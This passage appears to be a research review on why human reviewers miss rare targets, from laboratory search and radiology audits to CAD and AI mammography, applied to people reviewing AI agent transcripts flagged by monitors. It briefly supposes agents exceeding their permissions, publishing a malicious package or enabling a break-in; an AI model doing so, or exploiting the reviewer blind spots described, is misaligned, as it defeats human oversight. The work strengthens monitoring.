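Whether the participants were wrong to be so strict depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In 1,000 searches with 20 tools, those without the key missed about six and raised fewer than one false alarm. By the formula for the best criterion, an observer with the same d′ who treated both mistakes as equally bad would miss about four and raise about two false alarms. The participants' strictness therefore led to only about one extra mistake per thousand searches. But Fleck and Mitroff had told them to imagine airport security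 and said it was imperative not to miss a tool. If a miss is much worse than a false alarm, they were far too strict.

### Items that almost never appear

In most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues pooled, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of displays, because a volunteer would need a very long session to see enough rarer targets. Mitroff and Biggs (2013), in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, avoided this problem by analysing millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search luggage for illegal items.

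Of the 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found these items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The detection rate closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each halving of the frequency lowered it by about the same number of percentage points.

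These figures refer to the frequency of each kind of item, not of illegal items in general. Players who reliably found common contraband still overlooked the kinds that rarely appeared. Mitroff attributes this to searchers giving low priority to targets they seldom see. If this also happens in AI review, a reviewer who regularly catches agents exceeding their permissions could still overlook one publishing a malicious package. However, players also get less practice at recognising rare items, so comparing common and rare items does not by itself show how much of the difference comes from expectation.

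### When people widen the category instead

In 2018 Levari and colleagues reported what looks like the opposite effect. They showed people dots ranging from blue to purple, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. The share of dots from the blue half of the range gradually fell from 50% to 6%. As blue dots became rarer, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue. Similarly, people judged more neutral faces to be threatening when threatening faces became rare, and more borderline research proposals to be unethical when unethical ones became rare. Levari and colleagues called this prevalence-induced concept change; in signal detection terms, people's criterion became more lenient.

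Their participants got no feedback, while those in many search experiments learned after every trial whether they had been right. Lyu and colleagues, including Levari, tested whether this explained the contradiction. They analysed the answers of 51 online volunteers who judged coloured dots both with and without feedback. In each condition, 50% of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of the range, but this dropped without warning to 10% for the next 400. After the change, people called fewer dots blue when they got feedback and more when they didn't. Their ability to tell the colours apart, measured by d′, remained largely unchanged in both conditions.

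Lyu and colleagues suggest that people with feedback track their errors, while people without it can track only their answers. Suppose a person correctly identifies 84% of blue dots and wrongly calls 16% of the others blue. In 100 trials at 50% prevalence, they make eight misses and eight false alarms. At 10% prevalence, they make about 14 false alarms and fewer than two misses, although their judgment has not changed. If they hear about every error, it will seem to them that they are calling too many dots blue, and they may become stricter. Without feedback, they notice only that they answer "blue" about 23 times in 100 instead of 50. They may think they have become too strict and try to compensate by calling more dots blue.

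In a second experiment, 48 people judged whether shapes were rounded or bumpy. Feedback again made them stricter when the target shape became rare. Without feedback, people who had already done the trials with feedback kept their strict criterion, while the rest became more lenient.

Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, found that a strict criterion can persist even after targets become common again. Novices judged whether pictures of white blood cells showed blast cells, which are often a sign of leukaemia. Twelve of them first completed a block with feedback, by the end of which 20% of the pictures showed blast cells. The experimenters then stopped the feedback and raised the share back to 50% without telling them. The novices stayed strict for the next 120 trials, with a criterion of 0.83 in the first 60 and 0.91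 in the last 60. Similarly, a reviewer who has learned from feedback that problems are rare could keep assuming so after a new model starts to misbehave more often.

### Cox's two search experiments

Unlike someone judging a single dot, a person searching a crowded display can also miss a target by stopping too soon. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, tested whether feedback has the same effect on search. Participants in both experiments looked for a letter T among Ls. Each person did one block in which 80% of the displays contained a T and another in which 20% did, and Cox varied which came first.

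In the first experiment, 106 people got feedback after every trial. They missed a larger share of the targets in the 20% block and spent less time on displays without a T, as in the earlier search experiments. The second experiment had 98 participants and the same design, but no feedback. Prevalence had no reliable effect on the share of targets they missed or on how long they searched displays without a T, but they raised more false alarms when targets were rare. Cox suggests that people without feedback may suspect they are missing targets and become more willing to report one.

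Cox presented these results as a conference poster, and its abstract gives their direction but not their size. A prevalence of 20% is also far from rare. Without a block at 50%, it is hard to tell how much of the difference arose because people became stricter at 20% rather than because they had been lenient at 80%.

Other experiments confirm that feedback matters, but the reversal is less consistent. In a large online study of skin lesions, *How one block of trials influences the next*, Wolfe (2022) found the usual effect with feedback and only a weak, statistically unreliable shift the other way without it. In the blood-cell study, prevalence had little or no effect on novices or medical professionals without feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial enlarged the shift towards strictness by about one standard deviation. The shift averaged 1.8 across all the studies,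 so a sizeable shift must remain without feedback.

Fleck and Mitroff also found a strong low-prevalence effect without giving feedback, which seems to contradict Cox. But they had warned participants that tools would generally be very rare and showed the prevalence on screen before each set of trials. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe cite several studies in which people who knew that targets were rare became stricter without feedback. Feedback may therefore work largely by teaching people the prevalence. If so, reviewers who already know that nearly every flag is harmless need no feedback to become strict.

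### A prediction about one-sided feedback

These experiments suggest that AI reviewers, who hear about their false alarms but seldom about their misses, will demand more evidence than reviewers who get no feedback, and so will miss more real problems. Most of the errors they hear about are ones they would have avoided by demanding more evidence. In a 2012 experiment by Schwark and colleagues, participants who were falsely told that they had missed targets became more willing to report them, so the kind of error people hear about does seem to affect how much evidence they demand.

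This is only a prediction. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues and by Cox, participants learned of both kinds of error immediately after every trial. *When experience does not promote expertise* (2021), a study of security professionals checking identity documents, points out that nobody can give such feedback in real screening, because a screener would be unnecessary if the right answer were already known. Lyu and colleagues say that the effects of intermittent feedback are unknown. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect from feedback given only after a block of trials, though all six of their estimates came from one publication.

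The prediction could also fail because reviewers get little feedback. When targets are rare in the laboratory, most feedback confirms that the person was right to answer "absent", and Caruso and colleagues think these confirmations strengthen the bias. A reviewer who dismisses a harmless transcript usually gets no such confirmation. Misbehaviour is also a vaguer category than the letter T, and Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe report that people widen vague categories more reliably than well-defined ones. Reviewers who get no feedback and do not know how rare serious problems are might therefore start to escalate trivial ones. A company could test the prediction by giving two groups of reviewers the same seeded test cases and telling only one group about its false alarms.

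### What volunteers and simple displays cannot show

Many of the participants were students or online volunteers who worked an hour or two for course credit or a few dollars an hour. Their false alarms did not annoy colleagues, and nobody was harmed if they missed a tool. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence about people who have reviewed transcripts for months and whose mistakes have consequences. However, training does not remove the effect. The medical professionals in the blood-cell study also became stricter when they got feedback and blast cells were rare, though less so than the novices.

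Displays such as arrays of letters gave participants very little to interpret or explain away. The experiments can therefore show that rarity makes people search less and demand more evidence, but not whether it also makes innocent explanations more convincing. For the same reason, the finding that d′ hardly changes is weak evidence against Klein's view that expectations affect how people interpret what they see.

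Most of these experiments also require participants to give an answer for every display. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* (2022) suggests that this requirement may produce part of the effect, because participants who are unsure can guess whichever answer is usually right. People who watch a continuous stream for targets do not have to give these answers, so they may guess this way less. A reviewer who has to close or escalate each flag is much like the participants who must answer for every display, while one who reads a long transcript for anything odd is more like someone watching a stream.

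## Missed findings in working clinics

Unlike volunteers looking for a letter T, radiologists often see ambiguous signs that they can explain away. A faint round shadow on a chest X-ray may be early lung cancer or overlapping normal tissue. In 1949 Garland found that radiologists misread about a third of the films that contained an abnormality, and Waite, Grigorian and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* that the rate has not improved since. Researchers who track radiologists' eyes attribute many of these misses to wrong judgments, while those who audit clinical reports mostly attribute them to a failure to see the abnormality.

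### What eye tracking shows

Kundel and Nodine tracked clinicians' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, small round growths that can be cancerous. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes how they sorted the misses. A miss was a search error if the clinician's gaze never came within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, a recognition error if it stayed within that range for less than 600 milliseconds, and a decision error if it stayed longer. About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors. Wu and Wolfe (2019) say in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* that a variety of studies have found similar proportions.

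A smaller study, Manning, Ethell and Donovan's *Detection or decision errors?* (2004), attributed missed findings even more to judgment. Seven experienced radiologists read chest images containing 81 nodules and missed 27% of them. The researchers tracked the eyes of four of the radiologists on some of the images. These four looked at every nodule they missed, for 3.1 seconds on average and for more than a second in 65% of cases. They usually took less than a second to correctly pass over a normal area. The missed nodules were also about as large, sharp and high in contrast as the ones the radiologists found. Manning and colleagues concluded that most misses were wrong decisions, and suggested warning radiologists that the longer they deliberate before calling a spot normal, the more likely they are to be wrong.

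This conclusion depends on what a long look means, and Adamo and colleagues' objection to a single cut-off applies here too. Waite and colleagues give cut-offs from 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, depending on the type of image. If a subtle nodule takes two seconds to recognise, a radiologist who looks away after one second has not recognised it, but the rule counts the miss as a decision error. A radiologist could also recognise an obvious shadow and dismiss it in a third of a second, and the rule would count that as a recognition error.

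People may also stare at a spot because something about it bothers them, without thinking "nodule". Manning and colleagues suggest that a radiologist's mental picture of a nodule may be too similar to their picture of normal tissue for them to tell the two apart reliably. Such a miss reflects limited sensitivity (d′), and better reasoning about harmless causes would not prevent it.

The proportions also change with the type of image. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports relatively few decision errors in lung CT, where structures overlap less because the chest is shown as a stack of thin slices. In a virtual flight through the colon, most misses were recognition errors and hardly any were search errors. But CT gives the reader far more to look at. In one study cited by Wu and Wolfe, radiologists searched on average only 26% of the lung tissue, but that part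 contained 75% of the nodules. Skipping the rest was mostly good judgment, even though it guaranteed some misses. An AI agent's transcript can be both as long as a CT stack and as ambiguous as a chest film, so neither set of proportions is a safe guide to AI review.

### Why audits of reports give a different answer

In audits of errors that have come to light in clinical practice, 60–80% are perceptual and 20–40% are interpretive, according to Brady (2016) in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*. Patel, Stanton and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Factors for Perceptual-versus-Interpretative Errors in Diagnostic Neuroradiology*, classified 254 errors in scans of the nervous system and found 190 perceptual and 64 interpretive, a typical split.

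Audits disagree with eye-tracking studies mostly because an auditor cannot tell what the radiologist looked at. Suppose a radiologist looks at a shadow for three seconds, decides that it is a blood vessel and leaves it out of the report. An eye-tracking study would count a decision error, but an auditor sees only that the report does not mention the shadow. Waite and colleagues explain that hospitals do not track eyes during routine work, so in practice researchers label all omissions perceptual. An auditor can identify an interpretive error only when the radiologist left evidence of noticing the abnormality, usually by describing it but misinterpreting it.

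Asking radiologists afterwards where they looked would not help much, because people remember this poorly. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then marked 12 places where they thought they had looked. Their marks were no more accurate than their guesses about where someone else would have looked.

A rough calculation shows that the two sets of figures are compatible. If 70 of 100 errors in an audit are omissions, and the omissions divide in the same proportions as Kundel and Nodine's missed nodules, then about 32 of them are decision errors. Adding the 30 errors classed as interpretive gives about 62. With 60 omissions the total would be 67, and with 80 it would be 56. This is a poor estimate of how often radiologists explain findings away, because it applies results from nodules on chest films to every kind of scan and relies on the disputed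 cut-off. The interpretive errors in audits also include false alarms, which are not misses.

The auditors' categories are crude, but they reflect a real difference. In the study by Patel and colleagues, radiologists who overlooked a finding (a perceptual error) had been reading faster than those who misjudged one (an interpretive error), at 6.0 cases an hour compared with 5.0, and were further into their shifts. The odds that an error was interpretive were about twice as high for radiologists with five years' experience or less.

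One large audit comes closer to measuring how often radiologists explain findings away. Brady reports that Kim and Mansfield (2014) classified 1,269 errors that doctors at a US Army medical centre had discussed at problem-case conferences over eight years. The radiologist had simply not reported a visible abnormality in 42% of the errors, and had found one abnormality but missed another in 22%. The radiologist had identified the abnormality but attributed it to the wrong cause in only 9%. Another 6% came from relying uncritically on an earlier report, which can mean adopting a colleague's innocent explanation without checking it.

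### Cancers slipped into routine screening

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is rare, as laboratory volunteers do with rare targets. Birdwell, a radiologist, chose 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 from women who stayed cancer-free for at least two years. Over nine months, the researchers added these cases, under fictitious names, to the normal workload of an urban hospital's screening service, slowly enough that the share of cases with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each case went to one of 14 radiologists, none of whom reported recognising a case as planted. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 cases, half of which showed cancer, in a laboratory session of about three hours.

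The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%) in the clinic and 12% of the same 50 in the laboratory. They raised false alarms on 20% of the normal cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference small enough to be chance. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so all 15 were detectable.

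These rates give a criterion of about 0.2 in the clinic and −0.3 in the laboratory, so the radiologists demanded more evidence in the clinic. The value of d′ was about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, but with only 100 clinic readings this difference could easily be due to chance. The change in criterion alone could account for most of the difference in misses. If d′ had been 1.6 in both places, the same change would have raised misses from about 14% in the laboratory to 27% in the clinic.

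The figures also don't show that the radiologists recalled too few women in the clinic. At a prevalence of 0.3%, their error rates would be optimal if missing a cancer were about 270 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman for more tests. Someone who thinks a missed cancer is worse than that should want them to recall more women. The 30% is also a poor estimate of the share of cancers the service normally misses, because the researchers chose cases of varying difficulty and included some earlier mammograms that a radiologist had already read as normal.

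The main weakness of the study is that the radiologists knew the laboratory session was an experiment, so prevalence was not the only thing that changed. Evans and colleagues argue that a better design was impossible, because radiologists would have noticed a large increase in cancers in the clinic, and a laboratory session with realistic prevalence would have required thousands of normal cases. They also point out that any rival explanation has to account for why radiologists would miss more cancers when they believed they were treating real patients, since they should then have been more motivated.

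A false alarm in the clinic means worry and further tests for a healthy woman, while in the laboratory it had no consequences for anyone. This alone could have made the radiologists more willing to report doubtful shadows in the laboratory. Given the results with volunteers, rarity probably caused some of the gap between 12% and 30%, but the study cannot show how much.

Gur and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing different prevalences within the laboratory. Evans and colleagues report that prevalence did not change the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve in that comparison. This area measures how well readers separate abnormal from normal cases across all criteria, so it can stay the same even if readers miss more cancers because they have become stricter about calling a case abnormal. When Gur and colleagues reanalysed their 2003 data in 2008, they found that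 readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way that fits a stricter criterion.

Evans and colleagues also cite a study in which prevalence affected experts in cervical cytology, who examine cells for signs of cancer and, like mammographers, rarely find any. But as far as they knew, nobody else had tested this effect by giving professionals cases with known answers during normal work. The direct evidence from working clinics is therefore 15 missed cancers at one hospital. Nobody tracked the radiologists' eyes, so it is unclear whether they stopped searching too soon or looked at a tumour and judged it harmless.

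### When a first finding hides a second

Radiologists tend to miss a second abnormality after finding a first. In the 1960s, they named this tendency "satisfaction of search", on the theory that a reader who has found something is satisfied and stops looking. Adamo and colleagues report that the tendency can account for up to a third of certain kinds of reading error.

The term "satisfaction of search" has outlasted the theory behind it. Berbaum's *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect* describes an experiment in which researchers added a simulated nodule to chest X-rays that already contained a real abnormality. Readers missed more of the real abnormalities when the nodule was present. Shorter viewing time did not explain the extra misses, since readers looked at the abnormalities they missed for an average of 7.8 seconds with the nodule and 7.5 seconds without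 it.

A miss after a seven-second look counts as a decision error under any of the usual cut-offs, but the radiologist may have failed to recognise the finding. In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, a study that Adamo and colleagues review, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2000) had 20 people talk aloud as they read 58 chest X-rays with and without an added nodule. The readers' accounts suggested that most of these misses were failures of recognition, not faulty decisions. The misses that remained when people talked aloud may not be typical, but the results are still a strong reason not to treat every long look as a deliberate dismissal.

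Adamo and colleagues discuss two other theories. One is that finding a target prepares people to see similar ones, and in simulated baggage searches people did miss more second items when these differed from the first. The other is that keeping a first target in mind uses up attention and memory. People missed fewer second targets when the first disappeared from the display as soon as they found it.

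More recently, the effect seems to be that readers become stricter about what they report. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum and Krupinski report that adding nodules made readers more reluctant to report other abnormalities, but did not change how accurately they detected them or how long they inspected the images. When they reanalysed earlier studies, they found the same reluctance along with a loss of accuracy, and they do not know why that loss has disappeared. A reader who is reluctant to report a second finding may be explaining it away, or may just be less sure of it.

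A first finding can also lead people to explain away signs of a second problem. Eliot Siegel, a radiologist at the University of Maryland, gave Radiology Today the example of someone reading a scan who finds a lung tumour, assumes it is causing the patient's chest pain, and misses a perforated ulcer in the abdomen. The tumour is real, as the software glitch was in the earlier example with two possible causes, but the person reading the scan wrongly assumes that it explains everything.

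### Looking at something without noticing it

In 2013 Drew, Võ and Wolfe put an image of a gorilla into a lung CT scan. According to Wu and Wolfe, 24 radiologists were searching a series of scans for nodules, and the gorilla appeared across five slices of the last one. Twenty of the 24 did not report it. Those 20 spent nearly six seconds on the slices that contained the gorilla, and their eyes rested on it for about a third of a second on average. Wu and Wolfe conclude that most of the misses were recognition errors and that decision errors are quite unlikely. Psychologists call it inattentional blindness when people fail to notice something plainly visible because their attention is on something else.

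Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill (2017), in *How did I miss that?*, consider the gorilla experiment a poor model of incidental findings, such as a lung cancer on an X-ray taken to check for pneumonia. Radiologists know they should report such findings, but they have no reason to look for a gorilla in a lung. In the paper's first experiment, 12 people searched pictures for three particular objects and for anything belonging to three broad categories, such as masks or furniture. They missed 9% of the particular objects but 27% of the category members. In a second experiment, where only a fifth of the targets were category members, the figures were 5% and 37.5%. AI reviewers may have the same difficulty if they know exactly what one kind of violation looks like but must also watch for "anything else of concern".

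The instructions radiologists receive can greatly affect which abnormalities they miss. Radiology Business' *‘Inattentional blindness’ may cause radiologists to miss obvious abnormalities in diagnostic images* describes research by Lauren Williams and colleagues on a scan that showed a breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Many radiologists missed these when they were searching for lung nodules. When the researchers asked radiologists to report a broader range of abnormalities on the same scan, only 3% missed the mass and 10% the lymph nodes. Those with the narrower task probably never noticed the mass, because a broader request would have given them little reason to change their minds if they had seen it and wrongly thought it harmless.

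These experiments make it harder to conclude that someone who missed an obvious sign must have seen it and explained it away. *An Avoidable Cognitive Error in Chest Radiography* (Haddad, Salame and Tack, 2023) describes a 79-year-old man with a persistent cough and repeated pneumonia. His chest X-rays showed a dense round object in the main airway to his right lung. Radiologists failed to report it on three successive films over two months, until the doctor treating him noticed it. It was a metal dental crown, which he had probably inhaled. Haddad and colleagues reason that the radiologists probably saw the crown, because it was so clearly visible, but thought it irrelevant, and that the later readers followed the earlier reports.

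They may be right. The man also had a dialysis catheter and an electronic device over his heart, so a radiologist could easily have mistaken another dense object for medical equipment. But radiologists may also have failed to notice the crown at all, as 20 radiologists did with a gorilla.

### How hindsight inflates the number of misses

To decide whether a radiologist missed a cancer, reviewers often go back to earlier images and look for signs of it. By then they know where the cancer was, so they are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to believe wrongly that one would have predicted a known outcome. Brady cites a 1993 study by Harvey and colleagues, who reviewed earlier mammograms of women later diagnosed with breast cancer. Reviewers found signs of cancer in 41% of cases when they reread the images blind and in 75% when they knew about the later findings. Nearly half of the cancers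 that looked visible in hindsight were therefore not apparent to a blind reader.

Such knowledge may also explain higher figures. In a 1983 study of lung cancer screening, Muhm and colleagues found that 90% of the cancers detected were visible in retrospect on earlier X-rays, one of them on a film taken 53 months before. It would be unfair to conclude that the original radiologists had missed nine cancers out of ten. Even the 41% figure from blind review may be too high a standard for routine work, because reviewers who know the images belong to a study may expect to find cancer and report more doubtful signs.

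Hindsight also distorts the split between perceptual and interpretive errors. Auditors class an omission as perceptual if the abnormality was visible in retrospect, so this category probably includes some abnormalities that no reader could have been expected to report without hindsight. Excluding these would make interpretive errors a larger share of the total. Evans and colleagues largely avoided this problem because laboratory readers who did not know the answers found every cancer the clinic had missed. When an AI company investigates a break-in, its staff already know what a strange line in the transcript led to, so they will tend to overestimate how alarming it should have looked at the time.

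### How many misses are cases of explaining away

No study has measured how often radiologists notice an abnormality, attribute it to something ordinary and fail to check. Kim and Mansfield's 9% comes closest, because those radiologists saw the abnormality but named the wrong cause. Some of the causes they named may have been serious diseases, which would make the figure too high. It is more likely too low, because it leaves out radiologists who noticed a shadow, decided it was harmless and wrote nothing.

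Eye-tracking studies count these silent dismissals, but they also count other kinds of misses. In Kundel and Nodine's study, 45% of missed nodules were classed as decision errors, meaning that the radiologist looked at the nodule for a long time but did not report it. Manning and colleagues put the share at 65%, but they studied only four radiologists. Both studies used chest films, where innocent explanations are unusually easy to find, and the share seems to be lower in CT. Berbaum and colleagues' recordings of radiologists talking aloud suggest that many of these long looks did not end in a conscious decision. Radiologists who consciously decide that a shadow is harmless are also not explaining it away if they first compared it with an earlier scan.

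The best estimate is that radiologists explain away between a tenth and a half of the abnormalities they miss, and the share is probably lower for CT scans than for chest X-rays. More audits of the same kind would not narrow this range, because radiologists usually file the same report whether they dismissed a shadow or never noticed it.

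## How people judge findings a machine has already flagged

In computer-aided detection, or CAD, a program places a mark called a prompt on each area of a mammogram it rates as suspicious, and a radiologist decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. CAD is the closest medical equivalent of a person judging a monitor's flags. It also makes it easier to tell a dismissal from an oversight. If the program has marked a tumour and the radiologist still calls the mammogram normal, the radiologist has probably looked at the spot and judged it harmless. By 2016, more than 92% of American facilities that offered digital mammography used CAD, according to *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*.

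### How many correct prompts radiologists ignore

In *Clinically missed cancer* (Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2012), eight radiologists read 300 mammograms with and without computer-aided detection (CAD). Of the mammograms, 66 came from women with cancer and 234 from women who stayed free of cancer for at least two years. On average, the radiologists ignored 71% of the correct CAD prompts.

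That percentage covers a small and difficult group of cancers. The 66 women had 69 cancers. Practical Reviews' *CAD and Mammography* explains that radiologists missed all of these at the original screening, although at least one of two radiologists could identify them in retrospect. According to the corrected abstract, radiologists failed to recognise a correct prompt in 71% of "missed cancer cases". These cases appear to be the cancers that the software marked correctly but a radiologist in the study missed again when reading without CAD.

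The study's other results support this reading. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists prove hasty in dismissing breast CAD*, which covers Nishikawa's 2006 presentation of the study, reports that CAD raised the share of cancers found from 58% to 64%, or from about 40 to 44 of the 69. If those four extra cancers are the 29% of correct prompts that a radiologist accepted, each radiologist saw about 14 such prompts and ignored about 10. The 71% can hardly cover every correctly marked cancer. If the software had marked half of the 69, ignoring 71% of those would account for all 25 cancers that the average radiologist still missed, so radiologists would have had to find every unmarked cancer.

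In two British studies, readers dismissed correct prompts much less often. For *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) had eight readers use computer-aided detection (CAD) to reread about 10,000 mammograms from 1996. The software correctly marked 119 cancers, and the readers failed to recall 22 of them. The Computer-Aided Detection Evaluation Trial II (CADET II) compared one reader using CAD with the usual two readers. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports that, of 201 cancers with known prompt data, the reader using CAD recalled 160 and ignored 16 that the software had marked correctly. The breakdown by lesion type adds up to 172 correctly marked cancers.

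| Study | Which correctly marked cancers count | Share ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Nishikawa and colleagues | Only those the radiologist missed when reading alone | 71% |
| Gilbert and colleagues | All, including those the reader had already noticed | 22 of 119 (18%) |
| CADET II | All, including those the reader had already noticed | 16 of about 172 (9%) |

The different denominators could explain most of the gap. In the British studies, readers had often found the cancer themselves, so agreeing with the prompt did not require changing their minds. If the CADET II readers had already spotted 150 of the 172 cancers, only 22 prompts would have pointed to something new, and the readers would have ignored 16 of those, or 73%. If they had spotted only 130, they would have ignored 38% of the new prompts. The published results do not include this number, so the studies are compatible but do not confirm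 one another. The cancers in Nishikawa's study were also harder to detect, because another radiologist had already missed every one, whereas radiologists had detected 80 of the 119 in Gilbert's study at the original screening.

Some of the 22 ignored prompts in Gilbert's study may look correct only in hindsight. The researchers knew where the cancer was when they judged each prompt, and they counted it as correct if it fell on at least minimal signs of the cancer. Doctors had diagnosed 39 of the 119 cancers only later, some of them years later.

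### Why radiologists ignore correct prompts

False prompts from computer-aided detection (CAD) software far outnumber useful ones. Nishikawa told Yeager (*In CAD We Trust?*, 2012) that about four of every 1,000 women screened have cancer, and that a radiologist may miss one of the four. The software made about two false marks per mammogram, so the radiologist would see some 2,000 false marks for each mark that revealed a missed cancer. To train their readers to dismiss prompts, Gilbert and colleagues gradually cut the share of cancers in the practice sets from 25% to 5%.

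Radiologists are selective about which prompts they ignore, however. In Nishikawa's study, they accepted about 29% of the correct prompts on cancers they had missed. CAD also led them to recall 85 of the 234 healthy women instead of 76. Those women had about 470 false prompts in total, so the radiologists acted on roughly 2% of them. By the formulas given earlier, these rates give a d′ of about 1.5 and a β of about 7. With one useful prompt for every 2,000 false ones, that β is optimal if missing a cancer is about 270 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman, which is close to the ratio implied by Evans and colleagues' data from a working clinic. The radiologists may therefore have used a standard that suited their clinics, even though useful prompts were far more common in the study. This estimate is rough, and small changes in the inputs would alter it considerably.

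Radiologists may also have made up their minds before the prompts appear. American regulators require them to interpret the images before they see any prompts, according to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*. Stamatia Destounis, a breast radiologist in Rochester, New York, says in AuntMinnie's *Ignoring breast CAD detections cuts sensitivity* that novices believe the prompts, whereas expert readers "have already made a decision". But the radiologists in Nishikawa's study, who rated each mammogram before checking the prompts, still changed their minds about some of the cancers they had missed.

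A standard mammogram shows each breast from two angles. Nishikawa found that radiologists were twice as likely to reject a correct prompt if the cancer was visible in both views but the software had marked it in only one. Their caution makes some sense, because overlapping normal tissue can look like a mass from one angle but not from the other. But radiologists who always rejected single-view prompts would dismiss many correct ones. In a study that Destounis presented at the same meeting, the software marked 65% of masses in only one view. The missing second mark may not have caused the rejections Nishikawa found, because cancers that the software marks in both views also tend to be more conspicuous.

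The best-supported explanation is that many of the ignored cancers look ambiguous. In CADET II, the readers ignored 12 of 31 subtle cancers but only four of the roughly 140 more obvious ones. They ignored four of seven distortions, in which the tissue looks pulled out of shape, but only six of 117 masses. The size and number of the prompts made no clear difference, though with only 16 ignored cancers the trial could easily have missed an effect.

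Gilbert and colleagues did find that readers ignored cancerous masses less often when the prompt was large (three of 52) than when it was small (seven of 24). Their software drew larger prompts where it rated cancer as more likely. The larger prompts may have persuaded the readers, or the masses beneath them may have been easier to recognise. An experiment would have to vary prompt size at random to separate these explanations. There was no such trend for calcifications, which are tiny mineral deposits. Readers ignored three of 14 of these cancers with small prompts and six of 19 with large ones.

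Once a radiologist is looking at the right spot, a bare mark adds little information about what the spot is. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms, including 31 from women whose cancers were discovered only after a clear screening. CAD raised the share of cancers they found from 32% to 42%, but also raised recalls of healthy women from 17% to 24%. From these figures, d′, which measures how well readers tell cancer from harmless tissue, works out to about 0.5 with or without CAD. In Nishikawa's study, it was about 0.7 either way. The prompts hardly improved this ability and mainly made radiologists more willing to recall women.

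### False alarms and the "cry wolf" effect

When people start to disregard warnings after many false ones, alarm researchers call it the "cry wolf" effect. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a tracking task that resembled flying while an alarm warned them of possible conflicts with other aircraft. As the alarm gave more false alerts, the students complied with it less and did better at the tracking task. Ignoring the alarm thus had an immediate benefit, as ignoring flags does for a reviewer with a long queue.

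Frequent false alerts do not always have this effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 alerts warning controllers that two aircraft might come too close. About 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with higher rates of false alerts did not ignore more of the true ones or respond to them more slowly. They had often acted before the alert sounded, presumably because they had already seen the problem on their screens.

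This finding offers limited reassurance about AI review. Controllers can watch the aircraft without an alarm, while someone reviewing an AI agent usually opens a transcript only because a monitor has flagged it. An alert that is right about half the time is also worth checking every time. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* describes a West African system with a false alarm rate closer to that of an AI monitor, where 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months were false. Controllers who keep responding when half their alerts are false might not do so when nearly all are.

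Computer security offers a closer comparison, because analysts there have to work out what a flagged action meant. In *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), security analysts describing their experience of alarms attributed most of the supposed false positives to benign triggers, where the alarm correctly detected something but legitimate activity in the organisation had caused it.

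An alarm is easy to explain away when harmless activity can also trigger it. An analyst who has traced the same alarm to a scheduled backup fifty times has a plausible explanation for the next one, and may close it without checking whether a backup was running. Researchers can learn from interviews that analysts find most alarms harmless, but not how many real attacks they dismiss, because analysts cannot report attacks they never recognised.

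### When radiologists overrule newer AI

In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists and an AI program each read the mammograms of 54,991 women, and a panel of radiologists then discussed the flagged cases and decided which women to recall. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (2025), compared the cases that only one of the three had flagged. The panel recalled 14.2% of the 1,858 women flagged only by a radiologist, but 4.6% of the 1,886 flagged only by the AI. But among the women recalled, cancer was found in 22% of those flagged only by the AI, compared with 3.4% of those flagged only by a radiologist.

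These figures suggest, but don't prove, that the panel gave the AI too little weight. A panel that recalls only the most alarming of the AI's cases will find cancer in a large share of them, even if the 1,800 women it dismisses are all healthy. The AI-only cases also had less human support, since both radiologists had called them normal, whereas in the other group one radiologist had seen something suspicious. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes the researchers' caution that the signs the AI flagged may be less obvious to a radiologist. They planned to follow the women up to find out whether the panel had dismissed more cancers among the AI's flags than among the radiologists'.

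A German study offers an indirect check on whether the Swedish panel dismissed detectable cancers. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) used AI alongside two radiologists for 15,356 women. The panel recalled 149 (17%) of the 861 women whom only the AI had referred, and found 10 cancers. That is 1.2% of the AI-only referrals, compared with 1.0% in Sweden, where the panel recalled a much smaller share. If the Swedish panel had dismissed many detectable cancers, the German panel should have found noticeably more per referral. But the two programmes used different software, and ten cancers are too few for a firm comparison.

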